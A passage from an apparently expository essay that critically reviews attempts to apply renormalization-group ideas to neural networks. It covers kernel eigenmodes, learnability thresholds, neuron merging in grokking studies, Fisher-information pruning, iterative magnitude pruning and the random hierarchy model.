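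This is better evidence of coarse-graining with depth than falling rank, because it separates changes that persist from changes that die out. But the calculation holds only for small changes around a given set of activations. The surviving directions may differ from one text to the next, and replacing a word is not a small change. An analyst who kept only the seven or so directions found for one text would have no bound on the effect of the discarded directions in another text.

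## Eigenmodes of the learned function as the scale

The theory of wide networks splits the learned function into kernel eigenmodes, whose eigenvalues indicate in advance how much data the network needs to learn each one. Modes with large eigenvalues are usually broad, smooth patterns over the inputs, and those with small eigenvalues are finer. The eigenvalues can therefore serve as the scale, regardless of which layers compute the function. Depth provides no such fixed ranking, because the directions that survive through the layers can change from one text to the next.

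### The learnability threshold

Write the correct answers as $y(x) = \sum_k y_k\,\phi_k(x)$, where $\phi_k$ are the eigenmodes, numbered from the largest eigenvalue down and scaled so that each has a mean square of 1. A very wide network trains on $P$ examples to reduce its squared error. The *ridge* $\kappa$ is a noise level that sets how loosely the network may fit the training answers. If the ridge is large, the average output over many training runs and many random datasets is

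$$\bar f(x) = \sum_k \frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k + \kappa/P}\;y_k\,\phi_k(x)$$

Suppose that $\lambda_k = k^{-2}$, $\kappa = 1$ and $P = 10{,}000$, so $\kappa/P$ is 0.0001. Mode 10 has an eigenvalue of 0.01, and the network learns 99% of it. It learns half of mode 100 and 1% of mode 1,000. The *learnability threshold* is the halfway point, where $\lambda_k = \kappa/P$. For a power-law spectrum $\lambda_k = k^{-(1+\alpha)}$, this occurs at

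$$k_P = \left(\frac{P}{\kappa}\right)^{1/(1+\alpha)}$$

Four times as much data would move the threshold in this example from mode 100 to mode 200.

The threshold is an obvious place for a cutoff, and we can estimate the resulting error more directly than for most of the schemes so far. If the target also has $y_k^2 = k^{-2}$, the modes beyond 100 carry about 0.6% of the target's mean square. Their share of the network's average output is even smaller, because the network learns less than half of each mode.

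But the threshold isn't sharp. The network learns 90% of mode 33 and 10% of mode 300, so modes across a ninefold range are only partly learned. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the range would be 39-fold. Eigenvalues that follow a power law also have no sharp drop, which is where Greenspan and colleagues suggested placing the cutoff.

### Removed modes act as noise

When the ridge is small, dropping one mode must affect the others, even though the formula treats every mode independently. At $\kappa = 0$ the formula predicts that the network learns every mode perfectly, but 10,000 examples can't determine infinitely many coefficients.

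Howard, Jefferson and colleagues (2024), in *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes*, correct this by removing the modes in thin slices, starting with the smallest eigenvalues. Take a mode $q$ far beyond the threshold. The data hardly constrain its coefficient $f_q$, which therefore varies from network to network with variance $\lambda_q$, as it would before training. At a randomly chosen training input, the value of $\phi_q$ behaves like a random number with mean zero and variance one. Let $a$ be the error that the other modes make at that input. If $\phi_q$ is Gaussian, averaging over it gives

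$$\Big\langle e^{-(a+f_q\phi_q)^2/2\kappa}\Big\rangle \;\propto\; e^{-a^2/2(\kappa+f_q^2)}$$

To leading order we can replace $f_q^2$ by its average, $\lambda_q$, so removing the mode raises the ridge from $\kappa$ to $\kappa + \lambda_q$. After many such steps the ridge is

$$\kappa_{\text{eff}} = \kappa + \sum_{\text{removed}} \lambda_k$$

Leaving a mode out of the description means treating its contribution as extra noise in the answers. The full derivation averages over datasets by considering several copies of the network trained on the same data. For it to hold, the eigenvalues in each slice must add up to much less than the current ridge. Howard and colleagues stop the flow at the first learnable mode, so the amount of data determines where it ends.

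The table shows the size of the shift for $\lambda_k = k^{-2}$ and $P = 10{,}000$. Its last column uses an earlier formula by Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, who obtained an effective ridge without renormalization in 2021. Their formula has no cutoff and adds every eigenvalue, weighted by the fraction of its mode that the network fails to learn.

| Original ridge | Threshold mode, uncorrected | Threshold mode, corrected | Effective ridge, sharp cutoff | Effective ridge, gradual formula |
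|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 99.5 | 1.010 | 1.016 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 951 | 0.0111 | 0.0117 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 6,180 | 0.00026 | 0.00042 |
| 0 | None | 10,000 | 0.00010 | 0.00025 |

With a ridge of 1, the correction hardly matters. With no ridge, the removed modes supply the whole effective ridge, and the network learns about one mode per example. The sharp cutoff gives the right order of magnitude, but at zero ridge its result is about 2.5 times smaller than the gradual formula's.

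The shift also changes how quickly the error falls with more data. If $y_k^2$ falls off as $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the part of the target beyond a threshold $K$ is proportional to $K^{-\alpha}$. With a large fixed ridge, $K$ grows as $P^{1/(1+\alpha)}$ and the error falls as $P^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$. With zero ridge, $K$ grows in proportion to $P$ and the error falls as $P^{-\alpha}$. For $\alpha = 1$, a hundred times as much data reduces the error tenfold with the large ridge and a hundredfold with zero ridge.

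Yasaman Bahri and co-workers had already derived the same zero-ridge exponent from the power-law eigenvalues of many real datasets, to explain neural scaling laws. The renormalization argument for it is heuristic. At zero ridge, the effective ridge is about as large as the error, which is the limit of the approximation's validity. Howard and colleagues supplemented the argument with experiments in a 2025 revision.

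### When the removed modes depend on the others

Simply adding to the ridge is correct only if the removed patterns are statistically independent of the retained ones. Howard and colleagues show what happens otherwise in a small example, where the input is one Gaussian random number $x$ and the kernel contains only the patterns $x$ and $x^2 - 1$. The target, $x^5 - 10x^3 + 15x$, is uncorrelated with both, so the standard theory predicts an average output of zero.

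But $x$ completely determines $x^2-1$, so removing the second pattern can't add the same noise everywhere. It multiplies the squared error by

$$1 - \frac{\lambda_2}{\kappa}\,(x^2-1)^2$$

where $\lambda_2$ is the strength of the second pattern. Errors now count for less where the removed pattern is large. With this weighting the target does correlate with $x$, so the average output acquires a slight slope. Regressions on many random datasets of 100 points showed this slope. The effect is small. With $\lambda_2 = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 400$, the predicted slope is at most 0.03, while the target's typical size is about 11.

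The same dependence occurs in more realistic settings. If inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, the linear patterns of a fully connected network determine all the finer ones. Howard and colleagues argue that these patterns are still nearly Gaussian in high dimensions, because each is a sum of many weakly related terms. They treat the remaining dependence as a small correction, which makes the ridge vary from input to input. The coarse description therefore needs a function instead of a single number, much as the square grid of spins acquires extra couplings.

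### An interaction and a rescaling step

This scheme removes modes but doesn't rescale the ones that are left, so it has no way to classify a change as relevant or irrelevant. Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, add the missing step. Let $\Delta_k = f_k - y_k$ be the error in mode $k$. Their action is

$$S = \frac12\sum_k\left[\frac{f_k^2}{\lambda_k} + \frac{P}{\kappa}\,\Delta_k^2\right] + P\,U\Big[\sum_k \Delta_k^2\Big]^2$$

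The first sum reproduces the wide-network formula. The last term, an interaction of strength $U$, can arise from adding the fourth power of the error to the loss. Finite width also produces a term of this kind.

The form of the interaction depends on how the modes overlap. The fourth power of the error, averaged over inputs, contains products of four modes. If the modes behave like independent Gaussian variables, these products average to zero unless the modes match up in pairs. The remaining terms form the square of a sum of squares, so every mode interacts with every other, however far apart their eigenvalues are. This makes the interaction non-local along the axis on which the scheme coarse-grains.

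Let $\Lambda$ be the highest mode in the description. After removing the modes between $\Lambda/\ell$ and $\Lambda$, Peraza Coppola and colleagues rescale by relabeling each remaining mode $k$ as $\ell k$, so that the highest label is again $\Lambda$. They then adjust the size of $f$ to keep the first term in its original form. This multiplies the data term, $r = P/\kappa$, by $\ell^{1+\alpha}$.

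If the earlier example starts with 1,000 modes and $r = 10{,}000$, keeping only the first 100 modes gives $\ell = 10$ and raises $r$ to 1,000,000. The old mode 100 is now labeled 1,000 and has an eigenvalue of 0.000001, so the network still learns exactly half of it.

The interaction adds corrections from the removed modes. Suppose the target satisfies $y_k^2 = k^{-(1+\beta)}$. The equations are simplest when $\beta = 1 + \alpha$:

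$$\ell\frac{dr}{d\ell} = (1+\alpha)\,r + 4\Lambda P U\Big(d^2 + \frac{c}{\ell}\Big)$$

$$\ell\frac{dU}{d\ell} = 2\beta\,U - 2\Lambda P U^2\Big(c\,d^2 + \frac{c^2}{\ell}\Big)$$

Here $d$ is the average error in the mode at the cutoff and $c$ is the variance of that error. The first term on each right-hand side comes from rescaling, and the other terms come from removing modes. The step also generates a six-way interaction of order $U^2$, which Peraza Coppola and colleagues drop.

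If $U$ is positive, removing modes increases $r$, which is equivalent to lowering the ridge, whereas in Howard and colleagues' scheme the ridge rises. The two results are compatible because they describe different effects. A positive quartic term penalizes large errors more heavily, so errors in the removed modes push the remaining modes to fit the data more closely. Noise from a limited sample has the opposite effect, but the newer scheme's large-ridge approximation leaves it out. Neither scheme is complete, and Peraza Coppola and colleagues list combining the two as future work.

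### Scaling intervals

In ordinary field theory, rescaling multiplies each interaction by a power of $\ell$, and the exponent is the interaction's *scaling dimension*. The interaction is relevant if this dimension is positive and irrelevant if it is negative. The quartic term here has no single scaling dimension because the same mode appears twice in each square.

The error $\Delta_k$ has an average, which changes smoothly from one mode to the next, and a fluctuation, which is independent in each mode. Relabelling leaves gaps of size $\ell$ between the surviving modes. Because the average is smooth, it scales as if further modes filled these gaps. Each fluctuation correlates only with itself, so its contribution is smaller by a factor of $\ell$. When $\beta = 1+\alpha$, the averages contribute with exponent $2\beta$ and the fluctuations with exponent $2\beta - 1$.

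Peraza Coppola and colleagues therefore replace the scaling dimension with a *scaling interval*, here $[2\beta-1,\,2\beta]$, which runs from 3 to 4 for $\alpha = 1$. An interaction is strictly relevant if its whole interval is positive and strictly irrelevant if its whole interval is negative. If the interval contains zero, the rule doesn't classify the interaction. The interval's width depends on the interaction. It is 2 for the cube of a sum of squares, while an interaction that never repeats a mode keeps an ordinary scaling dimension.

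By this rule, every interaction without explicit negative powers of $k$ is relevant, meaning it grows as one moves towards the coarse modes. This counts against the hope that most details of a network will fade under coarse-graining.

### The Gaussian fixed point

Universality here depends on the amount of data. The flow starts at the finest modes and stops at the learnability threshold. More data moves the threshold towards finer modes, so the flow is shorter and the interaction grows less. When $\beta = 1 + \alpha$ and $U$ is fixed, the interaction's strength at the threshold falls as $1/P$ for the averages and as $P^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$ for the fluctuations. Two networks with different values of $U$ therefore approach the same learning curve, that of a Gaussian process. Particle physicists call this kind of behaviour *asymptotic freedom*.

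This seems to contradict Ringel and colleagues' finding that adding data at fixed width eventually makes the corrections to a Gaussian theory large. The difference comes from holding $U$ fixed, which makes sense if $U$ comes from a chosen loss function. Peraza Coppola and colleagues also derive the quartic term for a linear network with one hidden layer of finite width $N$. Matching the coefficients gives a negative $U$ whose size is proportional to $P/N$. Under the same scaling rules, the part of the interaction at the threshold that comes from the averages would then stay constant as the dataset grows, and the part that comes from the fluctuations would increase. I think the Gaussian fixed point result applies to networks whose width grows with the data, or whose interaction comes from the loss.

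The approach to the fixed point can also be very slow. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the values used in the paper's simulations, the leading part of the error falls as $P^{-1/6}$ and the slowest-decaying correction as $P^{-1/3}$. Shrinking that correction tenfold relative to the leading part would require a million times as much data. Peraza Coppola and colleagues acknowledge that the corrections could be significant at any realistic dataset size.

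### Numerical checks

To test the theory, Peraza Coppola and colleagues trained a linear model with a quartic term in its loss, using gradient descent with added noise. They generated synthetic data with power-law eigenvalues and targets, set $U = 0.05$, and measured the error in each mode over 50 million training steps. Renormalization predicted the average errors more accurately than either the Gaussian theory or a first-order correction to it, and it also predicted the variances considerably better. Its predictions were least accurate in the middle of the spectrum, near the learnability threshold, where fluctuations are still strong. This is also where an analyst might want to put a cutoff.

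In a second test, the researchers checked whether a smaller dataset could give the same errors. They trained one model on 1,000 examples and another on 500 with the same settings, and the second had larger errors. They then used the flow equations to choose a new ridge and a new $U$ for 500 examples, and the errors in the shared modes matched those of the first model.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because the large-ridge formula depends on data and ridge only through $P/\kappa$. Without the interaction, halving both would leave the average output unchanged, so the flow equations are needed only for the correction due to $U$. Peraza Coppola and colleagues call the exercise artificial and say it relies on strong regularization (a large ridge). They haven't yet studied the more useful problem of transferring settings from a narrow network to a wide one.

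The evidence for the scaling laws is weaker because it comes from comparing a numerical solution of the flow equations with an analytical approximation to that solution. The two agree for datasets of more than about a million examples, but the comparison doesn't include a trained network. The predicted loss is also a training loss, since the large-ridge approximation gives the same value for training and test error and so can't describe overfitting.

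Real data appear only in checks of two assumptions. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the eigenvalues fall roughly as a power law, and the overlaps among sets of four modes resemble those of random patterns. Both checks support the theory's assumptions but don't test its predictions about learning.

### Learning curves without algorithms

Of the schemes so far, these two come closest to a full renormalization procedure for trained networks. They have a definite scale axis, a cutoff set by the data, and a formula for how the removed modes affect the rest. They predict which patterns in the target a network will learn from a given amount of data, and how quickly the average error will fall. Canatar and co-workers get such predictions without renormalization. The main thing renormalization adds is a rule for deciding which additions to the theory matter.

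The eigenmodes are patterns over inputs, and a single mode can involve every weight, so they don't identify the algorithm that a network runs. If a network learns to close quotations, an eigenmode might capture the difference between single and double quotation marks, but it wouldn't reveal the circuit that closes them. Two networks that compute the same function by different circuits have the same coefficients $f_k$.

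The predictions are also averages over networks, datasets and inputs, and a small average error can hide a large error on rare inputs. For example, a mode that is nonzero on only one input in a million must have a magnitude of about 1,000 there to have a mean square of 1. A coefficient of 0.001 on this mode changes the output on those inputs by about 1 but adds only 0.000001 to the mean squared output. Such a mode would rank near the bottom by eigenvalue, because patterns confined to very few inputs have tiny eigenvalues.

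Language models differ greatly from the systems in these tests. The simulated network was linear, had a single output and trained on at most 1,000 examples. Its only source of interaction was a quartic loss. A language model has an output for each of many thousands of tokens, uses a different kind of loss, and can have a kernel that changes substantially during training. Peraza Coppola and colleagues think it plausible that changing the loss or the width would alter only the coefficient of the same leading interaction, as often happens in physics. They haven't shown this for a transformer, and their expansion requires the interaction to be weak.

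## Merging neurons and discarding parameters

Kernel eigenmodes coarse-grain the function a network has learned. An analyst can instead coarse-grain the network itself, by merging neurons that act together or deleting weights that hardly matter. Greenspan and colleagues list clustering and pruning neurons among the possible forms of explicit renormalization.

### Neurons without positions

Decimation removes every second spin, which makes sense because the spins are arranged in a row. Neurons in a layer have no such order. If two of them are swapped along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes the same function. A layer of 500 neurons has about $10^{1134}$ equivalent arrangements, and which neurons count as "every second neuron" depends on the arrangement. The analyst therefore has to define a measure of closeness between neurons before grouping them.

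In October 2026, Chen, Wang and colleagues did this in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* to study *grokking*. A network that groks memorizes its training examples early but fails on new ones until much later, when its accuracy on them rises abruptly. The researchers trained a network to add two numbers modulo 97, using half of the 9,409 possible pairs. It had one hidden layer of 500 neurons, each of which squares its weighted input. In all 30 runs, accuracy on the unseen pairs reached 99% between epochs 170 and 182 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Average accuracy rose fastest at epoch 145, which the researchers take as the centre of the transition.

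In place of a spin, each neuron $i$ has a number $s_i$, the sum of the squares of its incoming and outgoing weights. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is the second derivative of the training loss with respect to $s_i$ and $s_j$, so it measures how far the effect of strengthening one neuron depends on the strength of the other. For this network it is

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\big(\sum_n a_{ni}\,a_{nj}\big)\big(\sum_q u_{qi}\,u_{qj}\big)}{2\,n_y\,s_i\,s_j}$$

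where $a_{ni}$ is neuron $i$'s activation on example $n$, $u_{qi}$ is its weight to output $q$, and $n_y$ is the number of target values. Two neurons are strongly coupled if they respond to the same examples and push the same outputs.

To place the neurons on a line, Chen and colleagues give each one a coordinate $v_i$ and minimize

$$\sum_{i<j} |J_{ij}|\,(v_i - v_j)^2$$

with the coordinates adding up to zero and their squares adding up to one. The solution is an eigenvector of a matrix built from the couplings, known as the Fiedler vector. It tends to put strongly coupled neurons close together. Only the order of the coordinates matters from then on, so the neurons form an evenly spaced chain.

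### One merging step

Chen and colleagues merge neighbours on this chain in pairs, which turns 500 neurons into 250 blocks. The coupling between two blocks is the sum of the four couplings between their members. They summarize each chain by two numbers, the average size of the coupling between first neighbours ($K_1$) and between second neighbours ($K_2$). They calculated these before and after merging for 65 combinations of epoch and *weight decay*, a setting that shrinks the weights during training, and fitted a linear map:

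$$K_1' \approx c_1 - 0.45\,K_1 + 2.72\,K_2, \qquad K_2' \approx c_2 + 0.87\,K_1 + 0.40\,K_2$$

The map has eigenvalues of about 1.57 and −1.62. Both have magnitudes greater than 1, so small differences in the couplings grow in every direction, and Chen and colleagues classify both directions as relevant. They associate the positive eigenvalue with weight decay and the negative one with training time. Scale here is measured by block size, and training time is a control parameter analogous to temperature.

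Near a continuous phase transition, measurable quantities follow power laws whose *critical exponents* depend on how fast the relevant directions grow. Doubling the block size multiplies a relevant direction by $2^y$, with $y_t = 0.69$ for training time and $y_h = 0.65$ for weight decay. Standard formulas for a one-dimensional system turn these two numbers into five exponents. The researchers also estimated each exponent directly from training runs, without merging anything. The last column below shows the exponents when $y_t$ and $y_h$ are both set to 2/3.

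| Exponent and formula | Quantity in the training runs | Direct estimate | From merging | With $y_t = y_h = 2/3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 2 - 1/y_t$ | Variance of the loss across runs | 0.549 | 0.556 | 0.5 |
| $\beta = (1-y_h)/y_t$ | Change in the total of the $s_i$ | 0.545 | 0.503 | 0.5 |
| $\gamma = (2y_h-1)/y_t$ | Variance of that total across runs | 0.480 | 0.438 | 0.5 |
| $\nu = 1/y_t$ | Spread in the timing of the transition, as the modulus changes | 1.400 | 1.444 | 1.5 |
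| $\delta = y_h/(1-y_h)$ | Response of the total to weight decay | 2.001 | 1.870 | 2.0 |

The direct estimates differ from the merging results by between 1% and 10%.

### Testing the agreement

The five matching exponents are weaker evidence than they seem because they come from only two numbers, which are almost equal. The diagonal entries of the fitted map nearly cancel, so its eigenvalues are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign. A single round number also reproduces all five direct estimates to within 10%, as the last column shows.

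The direct estimates also come from short stretches of training. The fits for $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ each use a different range of epochs, over which the distance from epoch 145 changes by a factor of only about three, so a power law is difficult to tell from other curves. The variance of the total squared weight peaks at epoch 118, whereas physicists would expect it to peak at epoch 145 if that were a critical point. Still, the direct estimates roughly satisfy a relation among critical exponents, since $\alpha + 2\beta + \gamma$ is 2.12 and theory requires 2. This agreement would be worth explaining if it held over longer ranges.

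A more basic problem is that the scheme has no independent rescaling step. Chen and colleagues define a block's variable as the mean of its members' $s_i$, which makes the block couplings sums of four terms. If they had used the total, the same expansion of the loss would give averages instead of sums. Both eigenvalues would then be four times smaller in magnitude, at 0.39 and −0.40, so both relevant directions would become irrelevant. This ambiguity doesn't arise in the Ising chain, because the surviving spins still take the values $+1$ and $-1$. The formulas for the exponents also assume a fixed point, but Chen and colleagues linearize the map around the centre of the transition without showing that merging leaves the couplings there unchanged.

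The two couplings can't predict their own coarse versions either, so they fail the third test for a middle level, that a description should predict itself. Blocks that are second neighbours contain neurons three, four or five places apart, so $K_2'$ depends entirely on couplings that $K_1$ and $K_2$ leave out. The fitted equation for $K_2'$ must rely on correlations between near and distant couplings across the training runs. The fit also has little data behind it. It uses 65 points, but five of them get about 97% of the total weight, and each equation has three unknowns.

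Chen and colleagues find one negative eigenvalue and attribute its sign to keeping only two couplings. Taken literally, the negative sign would mean a disturbance reverses direction at each merging. They remove the sign by squaring the eigenvalue, as merging twice would, but they report no second merging from 250 blocks to 125. Repeating the step would test whether the same map still applies.

The chain is only weakly local. Coupling between the nearest neurons is on average 2.1 times that between the farthest, and $K_1$ and $K_2$ together cover 0.8% of all pairs. When Chen and colleagues put the neurons in random order, the coupling no longer varied with distance. But an ordering chosen to bring strongly coupled neurons together would produce some decline with distance even if the couplings were unrelated numbers, so a stricter control would shuffle the couplings before ordering the neurons.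 They also do not merge random pairs and refit the map, which would show whether the exponents depend on the ordering.

A line may also be the wrong way to arrange the neurons. In the known solution to modular addition, each neuron handles a wave of one frequency. The output weights for different frequencies don't overlap, so by the formula for $J_{ij}$, neurons with different frequencies have no coupling. The natural groups in a fully trained network would be clusters of neurons that share a frequency, which are also the groups an interpreter would want. Merging along the chain yields block couplings but not a smaller network that can be run, so no one can check whether the 250 blocks still add correctly.

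Chen and colleagues state several limits. They call their thermodynamic terms effective descriptions because a set of training runs is not a sample from thermal equilibrium. Their optimizer applies weight decay without literally adding the corresponding term to the loss. For the comparison of $\nu$, they also have to assume that the modulus and the chain of neurons obey the same scaling law, because the direct estimate varies the modulus while the number of neurons stays at 500.

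### The kind of transition

Critical exponents like these describe continuous transitions. At a *first-order* transition, such as boiling, two distinct states coexist and the correlation length usually stays finite, so there is no reason to expect the same power laws. In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) calculated that the same type of network, with squaring neurons and a modular addition task, has a first-order transition.

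In the theory of Rubin and colleagues, each neuron responds only to averages over all the others, so no neuron is closer to it than any other and a chain would serve no purpose. Before the transition, every neuron's weights fluctuate around zero. Then a second state, in which a neuron carries a wave useful for the task, becomes as probable as the first, and for a range of settings some neurons are in each state. With 1,000 neurons and a modulus of 401, this mixed phase begins when the noise parameter falls to about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175. Rubin and colleagues compare the specialized neurons to droplets in a vapour, though the neurons have no location in space.

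The two accounts don't directly contradict each other, because Rubin and colleagues vary noise, data or width in networks at equilibrium, whereas Chen and colleagues follow networks during training. In the calculation for modular addition, the network also trains on every possible pair, which removes the gap between memorizing and generalizing. But the calculation shows that an abrupt change in this kind of network isn't enough reason to invoke critical exponents.

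Larger experiments haven't settled the matter. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on modular addition with 13 prime moduli and ten training-set sizes, with 50 runs per combination. As the modulus grew, the change in the networks' activations became sharper and settled at training sets of around 40% of all pairs. The results clearly favoured a genuine transition over a gradual change. A closer look at larger moduli gave one sign of a first-order transition, but the runs didn't split into the two groups expected from coexisting states. Bi and colleagues leave the type of transition open, and they found one standard method for extracting exponents unreliable on their data. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) instead describes an effective dimension of the training dynamics that rises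 continuously through grokking.

### Directions that the data can't resolve

Instead of looking for distances between neurons, Berman, Klinger and Stapleton (2023), in *Bayesian Renormalization*, use the distance between models. Two settings of a network's parameters are close if it would take a lot of data to tell them apart. For a model that assigns probability $p(y\,|\,\theta)$ to data $y$, the *Fisher information* measures this:

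$$\mathcal I_{ij} = \mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial \theta_i}\,\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial \theta_j}\right]$$

If the parameters change by small amounts $\delta_i$, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is about $\tfrac12\sum_{ij}\mathcal I_{ij}\,\delta_i\,\delta_j$. Eigenvectors of $\mathcal I$ with large eigenvalues are called *stiff* directions, because a small step along them noticeably changes the predictions, and those with small eigenvalues are called *sloppy*. Berman and colleagues treat stiff directions as relevant and sloppy directions as irrelevant.

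The amount of data sets the cutoff. After a large number $T$ of observations, Bayesian inference gives a roughly Gaussian distribution over plausible parameters, whose width along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ is $1/\sqrt{T\lambda}$. Parameter differences smaller than this width can't be detected from the data, so a model can do without them.

Suppose that two neurons feed one output, $y = \theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$, plus noise of variance 1. Their activations $x_1$ and $x_2$ each have mean zero, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.98. The Fisher matrix is then

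$$\mathcal I = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.98 \\ 0.98 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 1.98 for the direction that changes both weights together and 0.02 for the direction that raises one and lowers the other. If the true weights are 1.1 and 0.9, the nearest point with equal weights is 0.14 away along the second direction.

| Observations | Width, both weights together | Width, one against the other | Can the data resolve the difference of 0.14? |
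|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.071 | 0.71 | No |
| 2,500 | 0.014 | 0.14 | Barely |
| 10,000 | 0.0071 | 0.071 | Yes |

With 100 observations, an analyst can set both weights to 1, merging the two neurons into one, with no detectable loss. This typically changes the prediction by 0.02, far below the noise. Deleting $\theta_2$ and leaving $\theta_1$ unchanged would change it by about 0.9. The data can't resolve a particular combination of the weights, but neither weight can be discarded by itself.

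However, like the ranking of eigenmodes, the Fisher matrix averages over typical inputs and can miss rare ones. For example, on the unusual input $x_1 = 5$, $x_2 = -5$, the original model predicts 1 and the merged one predicts 0. This analysis also leaves open whether stiff directions correspond to circuits.

Further down the table, more data reveals finer detail, so learning runs from coarse to fine, the reverse of renormalization. Berman and colleagues run inference backwards by removing observations, which widens the range of plausible parameters, fastest along the sloppy directions, and makes the predictions a blend of more and more models. They show that this process obeys the same kind of diffusion equation as a standard continuous form of renormalization. The coarse-graining parameter is $1/T$, and the inverse of the Fisher matrix determines how quickly each kind of detail disappears.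 The learnability threshold for kernel eigenmodes depends on the amount of data in a similar way.

In a follow-up, *Bayesian RG Flow in Neural Network Field Theories*, Howard, Klinger and colleagues (2024) apply this to field theories of networks. They describe training as a flow from coarse to fine, and removing trained parameters as the reverse flow. They find that this exactly matches ordinary renormalization for a free field, which has no interactions, when the information cutoff coincides with a wavelength cutoff.

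The theory assumes a unique best setting of the parameters, but in a real network, swapping two neurons always gives another equally good one. Real networks also usually pass over the same data many times, so training time isn't the same as the amount of data. Rubin and colleagues note that networks often behave similarly as training time or the amount of data increases, which makes training time a plausible scale but doesn't give the formula for the width.

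### The autoencoder test

Berman and colleagues tried a simple version on an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Theirs compressed images of handwritten digits from 784 pixels to 20 numbers. They calculated the Fisher information of each of the 15,680 weights in the compressing half and deleted the weights whose Fisher information was below a cutoff. The values had a large gap near 0.1, and deleting the weights below it removed more than half of them but barely affected the reconstructions. Up to that point, this method preserved the reconstructions better than deleting the same number of weights at random or deleting the smallest ones.

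Beyond the gap, removing the smallest weights did better. Berman and colleagues say they expected this, because their scheme had begun to delete relevant parameters. That explains why the error rises, but not why the cruder ranking by size does better. A likely reason is that the effect of deleting a weight also depends on its value. To leading order, the effect is $\tfrac12\,\mathcal I_{ii}\,\theta_i^2$. The Fisher ranking removes a weight of 1 with Fisher information 0.05 before a weight of 0.01 with Fisher information 0.5, even though removing the first has an effect of 0.025, a thousand times that of removing the second.

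The success below the gap may also have a mundane cause. Pixels near the edge of these images are nearly always blank, so the weights connected to them have almost no effect on the output. Training hardly changes these weights from their random starting values, so a ranking by size would miss many of them.

The experiment uses only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. In the two-neuron example, both diagonal entries are 1, so this method would find nothing to remove. It also leaves the remaining weights unchanged, whereas decimation changes the coupling $K$ to compensate for the spins it removes. The experiment supports Fisher information as a way to find unused weights in a small network, but it doesn't carry out a full renormalization step.

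### Pruning as renormalization

*Iterative magnitude pruning* does readjust what remains. It trains a network, deletes the smallest weights, trains the rest again and repeats. It can find *winning tickets*, sparse subnetworks that reach the full network's performance when trained on their own. Some winning tickets found on one task also work on related tasks, which *Universality of Winning Tickets* (Redman, Chen and colleagues, 2021) likens to universality in physics.

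Redman and colleagues argue that iterative pruning is a renormalization scheme. They match activations with spins, weights with couplings and the loss with the energy. They check that the rule taking old activations to new ones has three properties that physicists require: it is never negative, it respects the system's symmetry, and its probabilities add up to one. Any deterministic rule for deleting and retraining weights would pass this check, including one that deletes the largest weights first, so passing it doesn't show that a procedure keeps what matters. Mehta and Schwab's mapping has the same limitation. Pruning also removes a neuron only when it loses its last connection, so the number of "spins" may not fall.

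They measure a flow by tracking each block of layers' share of the total size of the remaining weights. They call a block relevant if its share grows by a constant factor at each round of pruning, and irrelevant if its share shrinks. But the shares add up to one, so they can't all follow exact exponential laws unless none of them changes. A "relevant" block here is just one that pruning thins out less than the others.

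In ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with four such blocks, the first three were relevant and the last irrelevant on both of two related image tasks. Winning tickets do transfer between these tasks, but the last block's exponent was −0.68 on one and −0.05 on the other. There was only one experiment per task, and the comparison included no pair of tasks between which transfer fails. In BERT, an early language model, the exponents for each layer were nearly identical across ten tasks. Redman and colleagues acknowledge that all ten used the same pruning pattern from one pretrained model, so the ten results aren't independent. Most of the exponents were also close to zero. Redman and colleagues suggest that BERT is near a fixed point, but the exponents show only that pruning thinned most layers at about the same rate. They also tried to measure a critical exponent for the error of pruned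 networks, but had too few runs for a conclusive result.

Later work has done little to develop the idea. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that finding winning tickets before training remains impractical, and *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (2026) says that the physics of pruning has received comparatively little attention. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) reports a negative result for physics-inspired compression of small language models. It also distinguishes Redman and colleagues' repeated pruning and retraining from a one-off decimation of a trained model's weights.

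Locality is the most promising lead for coarse-graining. *On How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields* (2024) studies how pruning a fully connected network can leave neurons that each read from a small patch of the input. At least in the layers closest to the data, the locations of these patches could then give the neurons positions relative to one another, which they lacked in the original network.

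## Scales in the data and in noise

Neurons in a layer have no natural order, but words in a text and pixels in an image do. Many researchers therefore look for the scale in the data and expect a network to inherit it during training. Greenspan and colleagues take this view and want to test it on synthetic data whose hierarchy is known in advance.

The best-studied data of this kind come from the random hierarchy model, a simplified picture of language and images that Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues introduced in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023). A top symbol expands into a string of $s$ lower symbols, each of these expands in turn, and the last expansion gives the visible data. Every symbol has $m$ alternative expansions, called *synonyms*. No two symbols share an expansion, so anyone who knows the rules can work back from the data to the top symbol. The rules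 are random but fixed for the whole dataset.

### A hierarchy worked by hand

Here is a two-level version with hand-picked rules, in which $s = m = 2$ and each level has three symbols:

| Top symbol | Expansions | Hidden symbol | Expansions |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | pq or qp | p | ab or ba |
| Q | qr or rq | q | bc or cb |
| R | rp or pr | r | ca or ac |

If all choices are equally likely, P might become pq and then abcb. The rules can produce 24 of the 81 possible four-letter strings. Suppose a network has to predict the fourth letter:

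| What the network knows | Chance of a | Chance of b | Chance of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| The third letter is a | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The first letter is a | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
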